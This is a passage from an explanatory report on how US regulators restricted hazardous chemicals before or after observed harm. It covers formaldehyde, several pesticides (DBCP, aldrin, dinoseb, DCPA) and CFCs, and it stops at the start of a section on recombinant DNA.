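Later studies of workers supported the basic finding in rats. In 2004 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified formaldehyde as a cause of cancer in people, mainly because of tumours in the upper throat, behind the nose. Scientists still disagree about the risk at low doses.

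The EPA evaluated formaldehyde again under the amended Toxic Substances Control Act, and in December 2024 it found an "unreasonable risk" to workers and consumers. EPA's *Risk Evaluation for Formaldehyde* attributes most of the workers' risk to short-term inhalation and skin contact, and also cites cancer. For cancer, the agency used an estimate in which even low exposures carry some risk.

A year later, under a new administration, the agency proposed to drop that estimate. EPA's *Formaldehyde; Updated Draft Risk Calculation Memorandum* (2025) still accepts that prolonged high exposure can cause cancer. But it argues that a level low enough to prevent eye and airway irritation would also prevent cancer, so a separate cancer calculation is unnecessary. The draft starts from 0.3 ppm and adds no safety margin for more sensitive people, according to CIRS Group's *U.S. EPA Releases Draft Update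 on Formaldehyde Risk Calculation, Seeks Public Comments*. By that measure, the average foam-insulated home that the CPSC described in 1982 would have been acceptable, though some homes might have exceeded the level in the first months after installation.

*EPA's proposed changes to its formaldehyde risk evaluation echo chemical industry demands* (2025), by researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF PRHE), accuses the agency of sidelining chronic illness to suit manufacturers. The proposal does have scientific support. In 2024 the EPA's own advisory committee on chemicals advised against the cancer estimate, and most of the information presented to it supported a threshold below which formaldehyde does not cause cancer. But protecting people from irritation protects them from cancer only if formaldehyde does not cause cancer in some other way at lower doses, and the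 1979 rat study was too small to rule that out.

The EPA took comments on the draft until February 2, 2026, and was still considering it that spring, according to the National Law Review. It has kept its finding of unreasonable risk, so it must still write a rule to control formaldehyde.

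## Pesticides: the same law with and without victims

The EPA has stronger powers over pesticides than over industrial chemicals such as formaldehyde. Under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), a company may not sell a pesticide in the US without a registration, a licence that lists the permitted uses and precautions. To get one, the company must show that the pesticide will not cause "unreasonable adverse effects" on people or the environment. The EPA weighs a pesticide's risks against its benefits, so it can accept a carcinogen that farmers badly need, whereas the Delaney clause bans carcinogens as food additives.

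The burden of proof stays with the company as long as the product is on sale. If new evidence suggests that a pesticide is dangerous, the EPA can cancel the registration, but the company may demand a formal hearing that takes a year or two. To stop sales during that time, the agency can suspend a pesticide that poses an "imminent hazard". The company can first ask for a quicker hearing, which takes about four months, but in an emergency the EPA can order the suspension at once and hold the hearing afterwards.

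The EPA has suspended one pesticide after factory workers became sterile, and others because of tests on mice, rabbits and rats.

### DBCP: a danger that companies knew about in 1958

DBCP, which Blum and Ames found as a contaminant in Tris, was itself a pesticide. From 1955, farmers put it into the soil to kill tiny worms that attack pineapples, bananas and other crops. Bingham and Monforton's *The pesticide DBCP and male infertility* reports that by 1958 its makers, Dow and Shell, knew that it damaged rats' testes. Charles Hine, a toxicologist working for Shell, had found that the testes shrank when rats breathed 5 ppm. At 10 ppm most males had testes half the normal size, and at 20 ppm every male was sterile. Around 1960 Hine told a colleague at a party that he might have found a male contraceptive.

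Hine and other industry toxicologists published their results in 1961. In one experiment, rats breathed DBCP for seven hours a day, five days a week, for ten weeks. At 10 ppm, their testes weighed 49 per cent less than those of unexposed rats. At 5 ppm, the lowest concentration, the testes weighed 18.6 per cent less, a difference that could have been due to chance. The toxicologists recommended keeping workplace air below 1 ppm and told employers to measure the concentration instead of relying on smell.

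Officials had doubts. FDA staff pointed out that even the lowest dose had harmed animals, and thought the proposed precautions looked inadequate. A Shell representative called Hine's recommendations impractical. The government registered DBCP anyway, with a recommended limit of 1 ppm. (Bingham and Monforton give both 1961 and 1964 as the date of approval.)

The Department of Agriculture, which approved the label, also hesitated. Shell assured it that 5 ppm had caused no reported harm and that people could smell DBCP at 1.7 ppm, which would warn them. The first claim contradicted Hine's findings, and the smell was a poor warning because anyone who noticed it was already breathing more than the recommended limit. The department accepted both claims. The label advised users to avoid breathing the vapour and to ventilate the area, but did not mention the testes or fertility. Almost nobody checked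 whether these precautions protected the people who made or sprayed DBCP.

### How workers discovered the damage

In 1977 several men at Occidental Chemical's plant in Lathrop, California, told each other over lunch that they were worried about not having children. Their union asked seven of them to get sperm counts, and all seven counts were abnormal. NIOSH's *Health Hazard Evaluation Determination* (1978) describes how Donald Whorton, a doctor who advised the union, retested five of the men in July and then examined 36 more employees.

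Whorton compared eleven men whose sperm counts were one million or less with eleven whose counts were above 40 million. The first group had worked with DBCP for three years on average, and the second for a few months. Three men with counts in between had worked with it for about a year. The men had no other symptoms that would have revealed the problem, and a physical examination did not show it.

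Bingham and Monforton give the results for the production area, where nine of 13 men had no sperm and the other four had very few. The measured exposures were far below those in the rat experiments:

| DBCP in the air (ppm) | Effect or limit |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | OSHA's limit from 1978 |
| 0.04–0.4 | Dow's plant in Arkansas, where half of 106 workers had few or no sperm |
| 0.29–0.43 | Occidental's plant in California |
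| 1 | Limit recommended in 1961 |
| 1.7 | People can smell DBCP |
| 5 | Rats' testes 18.6 per cent lighter |
| 10 | Rats' testes 49 per cent lighter |
| 20 | All male rats sterile |

The rat tests had correctly identified the organ at risk, but the limit based on them, 1 ppm, was much too high. It was a fifth of the lowest dose tested, 5 ppm, which may itself have been harmful. Applying the usual hundredfold safety margin to that dose would have given a limit of 0.05 ppm, about a sixth of the lowest reading at Lathrop.

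The rats had also breathed DBCP for only ten weeks, while the worst-affected men had worked with it for years. Shell and Dow knew by 1958 that DBCP passes through the skin, so a limit on DBCP in the air did not cover the whole dose. For the same reason, the air readings do not show exactly how little DBCP can make a man sterile. Hygienists also took the California readings in 1977, and exposures may have been higher in earlier years.

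The government now moved quickly. On August 23 the union asked OSHA for a limit of one part per billion (0.001 ppm). OSHA issued an emergency standard on September 9, seven weeks after Whorton's retests, and adopted the union's figure in March 1978. Eula Bingham, who ran OSHA at the time and co-wrote the account of DBCP, received a letter from the National Peach Council suggesting that workers who wanted no more children could volunteer to work with DBCP. Nobody challenged the rule effectively.

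The EPA suspended DBCP in September 1977 to protect the people who sprayed it, although early studies of sprayers had given mixed results. It made the ban permanent in 1979 for every crop except pineapples in Hawaii, and the US ended that use in 1985.

The government probably would not have acted in 1977 without the workers' results. The rat studies had been public for 16 years. In 1975 the National Cancer Institute also reported that DBCP caused cancer in rats and mice, but the inadequate warnings stayed for another two years.

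Companies kept selling DBCP abroad after the American ban. The containers used on banana plantations in Central America had labels in English and no warning about sterility. By the 1990s, tens of thousands of plantation workers in Latin America, the Philippines, Africa and elsewhere had allegedly suffered reproductive harm.

### Aldrin and dieldrin: from two refusals to a suspension

Three years before it suspended DBCP, the EPA suspended the insecticides aldrin and dieldrin without knowing of anyone who had got cancer from them. Farmers used them mainly against soil insects in cornfields. Aldrin quickly turns into dieldrin, which stays in the soil for several years. Shell was the only American manufacturer.

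The Environmental Defense Fund, the group that later petitioned against Tris, asked the EPA to suspend both chemicals in December 1970. In March 1971 the agency began the slow process of cancellation but refused to suspend them. It said the safety concerns came mainly from "theoretical data", and that measurements in the environment did not suggest an imminent danger. The fund sued, and a court told the EPA to reconsider in light of a report from its scientific advisers. In December 1972 the agency continued with cancellation but again refused to suspend the chemicals.

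The cancellation hearings started in August 1973 and were still going a year later, when EPA administrator Russell Train moved to suspend aldrin and dieldrin. By then the agency had more evidence. Pathologists had re-examined slides from three FDA animal studies of the early 1960s, and scientists using better methods had found more dieldrin in food than expected. The hearings were also taking longer than planned, and Shell was threatening to start making aldrin for the 1975 season.

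After a short hearing, Train suspended most uses on October 1, 1974. He relied on tumours in five strains of mice and on signs that dieldrin probably caused cancer in rats too. The suspension came nearly four years after the fund's petition, whereas DBCP was suspended about two months after the first abnormal sperm counts.

### The 1975 ruling

Shell, Florida citrus growers and the secretary of agriculture challenged the suspension. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld it in *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), with an opinion by Judge Leventhal.

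Leventhal held that the EPA did not have to prove aldrin and dieldrin unsafe, because FIFRA left the burden of establishing safety on Shell. A "substantial likelihood" of serious harm during the year or two needed for cancellation counted as an "imminent hazard," even if there was no crisis. The judges asked only whether the agency had substantial evidence, not whether they agreed with it, and disagreement from respectable scientists was not enough to overturn the order.

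Shell argued that mouse livers are unusually prone to cancer. Leventhal replied that Shell's own studies had found significant increases in malignant liver tumours in strains unusually resistant to such tumours. Shell also argued that extrapolating from mice to people was speculative, particularly when the EPA had not worked out how much dieldrin was dangerous. Leventhal accepted that the extrapolation might be "quantitatively imprecise", but thought it was good enough to show a substantial likelihood of harm. He cited the Second Circuit's vinyl chloride ruling from earlier that year, though workers had died in that case.

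Studies of people could not settle the question. Government surveys had found dieldrin in 96.5 per cent of human fat samples in 1970, 99.5 per cent in 1971 and 98.2 per cent in 1972, so scientists had no unexposed group for comparison. Shell blamed the residues on spraying, which it had already given up, and said that corn from treated soil contained no dieldrin. The EPA had evidence that soybeans planted after corn took up dieldrin from the soil, and that people then consumed it in meat and dairy products from animals fed on the soybeans.

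Shell considered one study of people more important than any animal test. None of 69 workers with more than ten years' exposure at its Dutch plant had developed cancer. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Shell Battles to Save Dieldrin and to Weaken Federal Controls* (1974), a commentary hostile to Shell, the EPA's witnesses objected that the workers had only about eight times as much dieldrin in their blood as ordinary people in North Carolina, and that cancer might take 30 years to appear.

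The group was also very small. The commentary gives a leukaemia rate of 1 in 60 among people exposed to the Hiroshima bomb. If dieldrin had given 1 in 60 workers cancer, the chance of seeing no cases among 69 men would still have been

(59/60)⁶⁹ ≈ 0.31.

At the hearings, the director of Shell's British laboratory said that even if a chemical caused cancer in rats, there was only about a 70 per cent chance that it would do so in people. The administrative law judge, Herbert Perlman, asked whether 70 per cent wasn't enough to support a ban. The director thought not, because such a rule would eliminate many useful compounds. The EPA found that farmers had alternatives to aldrin, which weakened his objection, and that they used much of it as a precaution against insects that might never appear.

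Leventhal ruled against the EPA on one point. Train had let farmers use up existing stocks, assuming that little was left or could be recovered. The court told the agency to look at that again.

### Heptachlor and chlordane

Shell also pointed out that farmers might switch to heptachlor and chlordane, related insecticides that caused cancer in mice too. The EPA had begun to cancel their registrations in November 1974. In July 1975 Train announced that he intended to suspend most of their uses without waiting for the cancellation hearings to finish.

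EPA's *Train Stops Manufacture of Heptachlor/Chlordane, Cites Imminent Cancer Risk* (1975) cites new animal studies and new reviews of old ones. It reports that about 98 per cent of people sampled had breakdown products of each chemical in their tissues. Heptachlor's main breakdown product reached the fetus, and mothers' milk contained residues of both chemicals. Train expected another 38 million pounds of the two insecticides to enter the environment during the 18 months that cancellation might take.

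This time Judge Perlman advised against suspension. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Imminent Hazards from Pesticides* (1976), he found that the chemicals "appear to be" carcinogens in mice, but he was "hesitantly unwilling" to call them conclusively carcinogenic in laboratory animals. Train accepted all 95 of Perlman's factual findings but overruled him in December 1975. Train thought Perlman had asked for more certainty than the law required. Once the evidence had cast doubt on the chemicals' safety, their manufacturer, Velsicol, had to remove that doubt.

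Velsicol had a better argument about timing. Cancer takes decades to develop, and the chemicals were already everywhere, so it was hard to see how another 12 to 18 months of use would matter. Train answered that exposure during those months could create an irreversible risk. That is a reasonable answer, but it stretches the word "imminent", because only the exposure would happen soon and any cancers would appear much later.

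Train stopped home and garden use at once, because other products were available. He let corn farmers continue until August 1976, since some of them could not switch in time for the next season. He also exempted several small uses for which growers lacked good substitutes, such as treating strawberries.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), Leventhal again upheld the agency, which had relied on five studies of mice and one of rats. Two of Velsicol's witnesses considered a tumour cancerous only if it had invaded nearby tissue or spread elsewhere in the body. But five of the company's own consultants agreed with the EPA's witnesses that cell changes in the dosed animals indicated malignancy. The court again told the EPA to find out whether it could recover existing stocks.

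### Industrial Bio-Test and rules for laboratories

The aldrin case had also raised doubts about whether regulators could trust company data. A Shell scientist testified that the company's published mouse study had left out 60 dosed mice without tumours, which made dieldrin look more dangerous than it was. He suggested some of the mice might have got caught in the food hopper. Shell's lawyer then said that nobody had lost any mice and someone had miscounted. Adrian Gross, an FDA scientist who had investigated other laboratories, advised checking the story before accepting it.

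In 1976 Gross helped expose a much larger problem at Industrial Bio-Test, the Illinois laboratory that had tested vinyl chloride on mice. It was one of the largest contract laboratories in the US, and companies had used its results to register many pesticides. While reviewing its rat study of the arthritis drug naproxen, Gross noticed results that looked too good to be true. Investigators then found invented data and animals that had died and rotted before anyone examined them. In one room, which staff called "the Swamp", a faulty watering system soaked the cages and drowned some animals. In 1983 a jury convicted three former managers of fraud.

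FDA inspectors had also found careless work at the drug company G. D. Searle. The agency proposed rules for good laboratory practice in November 1976 and issued them in 1978. The EPA adopted similar rules for pesticide and chemical tests in 1983. Under these rules, each study needs a written plan and a director responsible for it. A separate quality unit must check the work, and the laboratory must keep its raw data and specimens for inspectors to examine.

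Regulators had made companies responsible for proving safety. They wrote these rules after learning that some of the evidence was false, not in response to a field disaster. Good laboratory practice makes results harder to invent, but it does not make a weak experiment more informative. The ten-week DBCP study could have followed every rule and still led to the same unsafe limit.

The EPA had to work out which of Industrial Bio-Test's studies it could still use and found most of the important ones invalid. Companies had to replace those studies but could generally keep selling the pesticides in the meantime.

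### Dinoseb: a ban based on birth defects in rabbits

Farmers had used dinoseb, mainly as a weedkiller, for nearly 40 years. In 1986 a company told the EPA about worrying test results, and officials warned pregnant women not to use dinoseb, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dinoseb Banned as Herbicide; Danger to Workers Cited*. On October 7 the EPA issued an emergency order that stopped all sales and use of some 300 dinoseb products.

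The order (Federal Register, 1986) relies mainly on new studies of birth defects. Scientists had fed pregnant rabbits 0, 1, 3 or 10 milligrams of dinoseb per kilogram of body weight a day. At the highest dose, 11 of 16 litters had defects, including damage to the brain, spinal cord and skeleton, although the mothers showed no signs of illness. The EPA treated 3 milligrams as the no-effect dose, although one fetus in that group had similar defects. It estimated that some workers absorbed about as much as, or more than, the rabbits given the highest dose. About 45,000 people applied dinoseb, including up to 2,200 women.

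Unlike aldrin, dinoseb had known victims, but their cases were poisonings and injuries, not harm to fetuses. In 1983 a farmworker in Texas died after a backpack sprayer apparently leaked dinoseb onto his skin. Doctors in California reported an average of about 18 poisonings or injuries a year from dinoseb and closely related pesticides. These cases had not led to a ban. In the 1986 order, the EPA used the poisonings partly as evidence of exposure. It reasoned that if many people absorbed enough dinoseb to fall ill, even more probably absorbed enough to harm a fetus.

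Four manufacturers asked for a hearing but withdrew within two weeks. The main challenge came from fruit and vegetable growers in the Pacific Northwest, who sued in April 1987. They said that no other available product controlled their weeds, especially black nightshade, and that they could lose $39.2 million in crops that year. Kozinski (1988) recounts in *Love v. Thomas* that a lawyer for Oregon told the appeals court the case was about "whether we'll be able to have raspberries next year".

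A district judge found the order arbitrary because the EPA knew so little about dinoseb's benefits in the region. He let the growers use dinoseb under 12 conditions, one of which barred women under 45 from helping to apply it. In January 1988 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld part of his ruling. A divided court held that growers could sue even after the manufacturers had given up. The majority also agreed that the EPA should have looked into local economic effects that seemed small nationally.

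Unions representing farmworkers asked the Supreme Court to review the decision to let the growers sue. In the Justice Department's *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. Love* (1989), government lawyers called the decision "clearly incorrect" but not important enough to review. The Court declined the case.

By then the EPA had ended the dispute by agreement with the last two manufacturers. The Justice Department's *Northwest Food Processors Association v. Reilly* (1990) explains that they accepted cancellation, which the EPA ordered in June 1988. In return, the agency allowed farmers to use existing stocks under protective conditions and agreed on how the manufacturers could claim compensation. Food processors demanded a full study of risks and benefits, but the Ninth Circuit upheld the cancellation in 1989. A hearing would have achieved nothing, because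 no company was still willing to sell dinoseb.

### DCPA: a study that arrived six years late

The EPA did not issue another emergency suspension for almost 40 years. In August 2024 it suspended DCPA (Dacthal), a weedkiller used mainly on broccoli, cabbage, onions and similar crops.

Earlier tests had suggested that DCPA affected rats' thyroids. In 2013 the EPA ordered its only manufacturer, AMVAC, to provide more than 20 studies, including one comparing thyroid hormones in pregnant rats with those in their young. That study was due in January 2016, according to EPA (2024), but AMVAC delivered it in August 2022, four months after the agency had threatened to suspend the product over missing data. AMVAC had the burden of proof but little reason to hurry, because DCPA stayed on sale and farmers could use it throughout the delay.

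According to the emergency order in the Federal Register (2024), pregnant rats could take 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day without any effect on their own thyroids, but 1 milligram lowered thyroid hormones in their fetuses. At 0.1 milligrams the fetuses were unaffected. The EPA wanted to keep human exposure 100 times lower than that, at 0.001 milligrams, to allow a factor of ten for differences between rats and people and another ten for differences among people.

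The highest estimated exposure for workers who handled DCPA was 2.42 milligrams, more than twice the dose that had affected fetal rats. Even with the best available protection, 37 of the 39 handling tasks the EPA assessed were too risky. Workers had to stay out of treated fields for 12 hours under the label, but for many crops the fields stayed unsafe for 25 days or more. The EPA said in its press release that some pregnant workers' exposure was four to 20 times the safe level. That is far lower than the order's figures imply, apparently because the press release left out the hundredfold margin.

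The EPA did not identify any child harmed by DCPA, and it explained why such a child would be hard to find. Low thyroid hormone before birth can impair brain development and lower IQ, but the damage may not be obvious in a newborn. Parents or doctors who notice a problem years later are unlikely to connect it with a weedkiller. DCPA could therefore have harmed many children without causing a visible disaster.

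In April 2024 AMVAC stopped selling its last DCPA product for farmers and proposed tighter restrictions. The EPA replied that growers still had supplies, that it could not enforce a voluntary halt, and that the proposed measures would not make DCPA safe. It also examined the economic effects crop by crop, which it had failed to do for dinoseb. It concluded that growers of crops such as kale and bok choy might lose up to 20 per cent of their revenue, but consumers would notice almost no difference. The agency cited *Love v. Thomas*, and the dinoseb defeat probably explains why it took so much care over the economic analysis.

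According to EPA (2024), AMVAC wrote on August 19, 13 days after the EPA announced the suspension, that it would cancel its remaining American products. It later said that it would also cancel its registrations abroad. DBCP, by contrast, had stayed on sale in other countries after the US banned it. By the time AMVAC acted, 11 years had passed since the EPA first demanded the thyroid study.

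## CFCs: limits based on chemistry before ozone loss was seen

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that barely react with anything, so animal tests like those that counted against DCPA gave little reason to restrict them. Manufacturers had introduced them as a safe replacement for refrigerants that were flammable, corrosive or toxic. They also worked well as propellants, and Visionlearning's *Scientific Research* puts sales of CFC aerosol cans at 2.3 billion a year by 1968.

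In 1974 two chemists worked out that CFCs could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The US banned most aerosol uses in 1978, seven years before anyone reported a hole in the ozone layer. Countries agreed on a treaty to limit CFCs worldwide two years after that report, and people still disagree about whether the discovery of the hole led to the treaty.

### The 1974 argument

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of two. Most of it is in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 kilometres up, where it absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn and skin cancer. *The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion* recounts that ozone first became a political issue in the US in the early 1970s, during the debate over supersonic airliners. Scientists feared that nitrogen oxides from the planes' exhaust would destroy ozone. They had already studied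 much of the chemistry when Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, asked what happened to CFCs after use.

Measurements suggested that the air held roughly as much of the two main CFCs as industry had ever made, so very little had disappeared. Molina and Rowland looked for something near the ground that could remove them. Rain and seawater could not, because CFCs hardly dissolve in water. Hydroxyl, a reactive molecule that removes many other gases from the air, does not react with them. Sunlight near the ground cannot break them up either, because they absorb only short-wavelength ultraviolet light, which oxygen and ozone higher up filter out.

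CFCs therefore last long enough to drift into the stratosphere. At about 20 to 40 kilometres they meet ultraviolet light strong enough to split off a chlorine atom. For one of the two common CFCs, the reaction is

CFCl₃ + ultraviolet light → CFCl₂ + Cl.

The free chlorine atom then takes part in two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction turns an ozone molecule into ordinary oxygen. The second releases the chlorine atom, which can attack another ozone molecule. Together they convert O₃ + O into 2 O₂. The chlorine is a catalyst and is not used up, so a small amount can destroy a great deal of ozone. Chlorine may also react with methane to form hydrogen chloride, which interrupts the cycle, but hydroxyl can free the chlorine again. The cycle ends permanently only when chlorine compounds sink into the lower atmosphere and rain removes them.

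Molina and Rowland estimated that CFC molecules would last 40 to 150 years. The atmosphere already held about five years' worth of production. If production stayed constant, the amount would rise until losses matched production, which happens when the air holds one average lifetime's worth. That would be between

40 / 5 = 8 and 150 / 5 = 30

times the existing amount. Molina and Rowland gave a range of 10 to 30. They calculated that CFCs would then release about as many chlorine atoms as the number of nitric oxide molecules that other scientists expected from a supersonic fleet. Those scientists thought the planes would destroy 6 per cent of the world's ozone, and chlorine was the more efficient catalyst.

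The long lifetimes also made it risky to wait for visible damage. If a CFC lasts 100 years on average, about 61 per cent of it (e⁻⁰·⁵) is still in the air 50 years after emissions stop. Ozone loss would keep growing for some time after anyone noticed it, because CFCs already released near the ground would still be rising into the stratosphere.

### What chemists had measured and what they had modelled

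The laboratory evidence consisted of measurements that other chemists could repeat. Molina and Rowland measured how strongly CFCs absorb ultraviolet light over a wider range of wavelengths than earlier researchers had. Other laboratories had measured how fast chlorine and chlorine monoxide (ClO) react. Field measurements provided the concentrations of CFCs in the air.

Molina and Rowland predicted the size of the ozone loss with a model that treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column and represented all its winds and turbulence by an assumed rate of mixing. The strength of ultraviolet light at 30 kilometres was uncertain by a factor of two or three, and scientists knew only roughly how much hydroxyl the stratosphere contained. The calculations also covered only reactions between gases, because almost nobody had studied the reactions of chlorine compounds on the surfaces of particles,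 which later proved important in Antarctica.

Nobody had yet detected chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere or any loss of ozone due to CFCs. To predict harm to people, scientists also had to estimate how much more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and how many cancers it would cause. Rabin points out in *Ozone Depletion Revisited* that the theory was worrying only in combination with this research on radiation.

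### Shoppers, states and the aerosol ban

Press reports about the theory led many Americans to give up aerosol sprays. In June 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs as propellants. Oregon passed the first state ban that year, to take effect in 1977. A federal task force reported in 1975 that the concern was legitimate and recommended restrictions by January 1978 if the National Academy of Sciences confirmed the danger.

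The Academy's work took longer than planned. Early in 1976 Rowland, Molina and a colleague found that chlorine nitrate, a compound that temporarily ties up chlorine, might last longer in the stratosphere than they had assumed. Modellers redid their calculations, and some briefly predicted almost no ozone loss. In September the Academy published two reports, one on the atmospheric science and one on its implications. It estimated that the eventual loss would most likely be about 7 per cent if emissions continued at the 1973 rate, with a range of 2 to 20 per cent. The Academy thought regulation would almost certainly be necessary, but advised the government to wait up to two years for better measurements.

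Officials started sooner, in October 1976, when the FDA and the EPA said they would phase out non-essential aerosol uses of CFCs. Alexander Schmidt, the FDA commissioner, argued that the benefit of the sprays was negligible and the possible risk catastrophic. The agencies issued their final rules in March 1978, the FDA under the food and drug law and the EPA under the new Toxic Substances Control Act, which later proved hard to apply to asbestos. Companies had to stop making CFCs for most aerosols that October and stop filling cans with them in December. The rules exempted some products, including asthma inhalers.

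Meanwhile, Congress had amended the Clean Air Act in 1977 to require the EPA to sponsor research, report back and regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere in a way that endangers health or welfare. A prediction could meet that standard, so the agency did not have to wait for measured ozone loss or identified victims.

Chemistry and modelling clearly led to the aerosol ban, since there was no field disaster to explain it. They did so partly by influencing consumers, who had already shrunk the market before the ban. Companies could replace CFCs with butane or propane, which were cheaper though flammable, or sell pumps and roll-on deodorants instead. This helps explain why the ban met so little resistance by 1978, even though CFC manufacturers had called the theory unproven. The ban did not cover refrigerators, air conditioners, foams or the cleaning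 of electronic parts, where CFCs had no comparable substitutes.

### Why the next rules stalled

Over the next few years the Academy's estimates of eventual ozone loss rose and then fell. Each assumed that emissions would stay roughly constant:

| Academy report | Estimated eventual ozone loss |
|---|---|
| 1976 | about 7 per cent |
| 1979 | 16.5 per cent |
| 1982 | 5–9 per cent |
| 1984 | 2–4 per cent |

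Most of the changes came from better knowledge of the chemistry. In 1977, for example, chemists found that nitric oxide reacts with a hydrogen compound, HO₂, much faster than they had thought, which raised the predicted loss. Later measurements of other reactions lowered it.

In 1980, when the estimate was highest, the EPA considered limiting all CFC production. Reagan's appointees let the proposal lapse as the estimates fell, and Du Pont, the largest manufacturer, cut back its search for substitutes. Many people also thought the problem was over once CFC aerosols were gone from the US. Europe had done less than the US. The University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's* lists only one European measure, a voluntary agreement in 1979 to limit production.

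The falling estimates of ozone loss were a weak reason to stop adding limits. They still predicted some loss, and they changed so often that nobody could be confident in the latest one. They also assumed constant emissions, but by the mid-1980s world production was growing again by several per cent a year. In 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a campaign group, sued the EPA for neglecting its duties under the 1977 amendments, and the agency agreed to a timetable for deciding on further limits. Congress had passed those amendments based on a prediction, so the EPA was under legal pressure to act before the ozone hole became public.

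### The hole and the treaty

In March 1985, 20 countries signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on ozone research but set no limits on CFCs. The US, Canada and the Nordic countries had wanted a worldwide aerosol ban. The European Community preferred a cap on the capacity to make CFCs, which would have cost its producers little because they had spare capacity. The delegates could not agree but planned to negotiate a separate protocol on CFCs by 1987.

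Two months later Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. Satellite data confirmed the loss, which no model had predicted, and showed that it covered most of Antarctica.

Farman and his colleagues suspected chlorine, but others proposed that changing winds were bringing in air with little ozone, or that strong solar activity had produced more nitrogen oxides. Scientists were testing these explanations while delegates were still negotiating. On September 16, 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It required richer countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries got ten more years. The protocol also restricted trade with countries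 that stayed out and required regular scientific reviews so that members could change the limits.

*The successful international response to stratospheric ozone depletion* (Hammitt 2009) gives the more familiar sequence, in which national spray-can bans proved inadequate, scientists discovered the hole, and countries then agreed to limit CFCs. The timing fits the idea that the hole forced an agreement, because governments that had failed to agree on any cuts in March 1985 accepted a 50 per cent cut 30 months later. The public could also see the hole in satellite pictures, which made it more like a focusing event than a table of reaction rates could be. The political scientist Karen Litfin argued that the hole made precaution seem reasonable to delegates, even though they did not formally rely on the hole.

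Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, maintained that delegates had deliberately disregarded the ozone hole because nobody had established its cause. The terms of the protocol support his account. Negotiators worked from models of gradual worldwide ozone loss, which did not reproduce the hole. The 50 per cent cut was a compromise between the US, which had called for eventual cuts of up to 95 per cent, and the European Community, which had at first wanted much less.

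Other reasons for agreement had become stronger. Production was rising, and a large international assessment published in 1986 found that continued growth could cause serious ozone loss. The EPA estimated that uncontrolled growth would cause more than 150 million extra skin cancers among Americans alive then or born by 2075. In 1986 Du Pont accepted the need for global limits and said it could develop substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them. American companies were already subject to the aerosol ban and might face stricter domestic rules, so they had reason to want the same limits on their foreign competitors.

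Some treaty was therefore likely even without the ozone hole. Talks were already planned, and the US had its own legal and commercial reasons to press for limits. The hole probably made Europe more willing to accept large cuts, but Benedick's account and the content of the protocol suggest that it was not the formal basis for them. The hole is also an awkward example of a field disaster, because scientists needed instruments to see the environmental damage and nobody could identify anyone it had hurt.

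CFC regulation did not closely follow the conventional account, which Pielke describes in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* as a linear sequence from certain science to public demand, then political action and finally substitutes. American consumers and regulators acted in the 1970s while the science was uncertain, and substitutes for aerosols came before the ban. In 1987 governments agreed to large cuts while scientists were still arguing about the most dramatic evidence.

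### The measurements that ended CFC production

In August and September 1987, NASA flew research aircraft from southern Chile over Antarctica. In late August, their instruments measured very high levels of chlorine monoxide, the compound that forms when chlorine attacks ozone, while much of the ozone was still there. By September 16, the day delegates signed the Montreal Protocol, ozone had fallen steeply in the same air. Along the flight path, ozone dropped where chlorine monoxide rose, a pattern that winds alone could not easily explain. The scientists announced their first results about two weeks after the signing.

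The hole confirmed Molina and Rowland's main claim, that chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone, but the loss came through reactions they had not included. In the Antarctic winter, chlorine compounds that are normally harmless to ozone react on the particles of very cold clouds and release chlorine in a form that sunlight can split. The second reaction of the 1974 cycle is slow there because free oxygen atoms are scarce. Instead, two molecules of chlorine monoxide combine, and sunlight breaks up the product and frees the chlorine. The models had badly underestimated how much ozone chlorine could destroy over Antarctica.

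In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists organised by NASA, concluded that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic ozone hole. After allowing for natural variation, it also found that ozone had fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent between 1969 and 1986 over a band that includes most of the US and Europe.

Du Pont had long resisted the theory, according to NJIT's *Stratospheric Ozone Layer Depletion*. Early that March its chairman told senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Nine days after the panel reported, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. In London in 1990 the protocol's members agreed to end CFC production in richer countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. Field evidence explains these tighter limits far better than it explains the original protocol, because scientists had now linked the loss to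 CFCs and shown that halving production would not be enough. The scheduled reviews let governments tighten the limits without negotiating a new treaty.

Countries have now phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. Ozone is expected to return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the 2022 scientific assessment, as summarised in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The size of the hole still varies from year to year with the weather. In 2026 it was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, but NOAA (2026) reported that long-term recovery remained on track.

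## Biotechnology: rules before harm, and rules after accidents

Four weeks after Molina and Rowland published their paper on CFCs, eleven biologists published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking colleagues around the world to hold off on some experiments with *recombinant DNA*. Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms, usually so that bacteria will copy the result. Unlike Molina and Rowland, who could point to reactions that chemists had measured, the biologists had no experiment that showed any danger, and they admitted that they were judging a potential risk.

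### The pause of 1974

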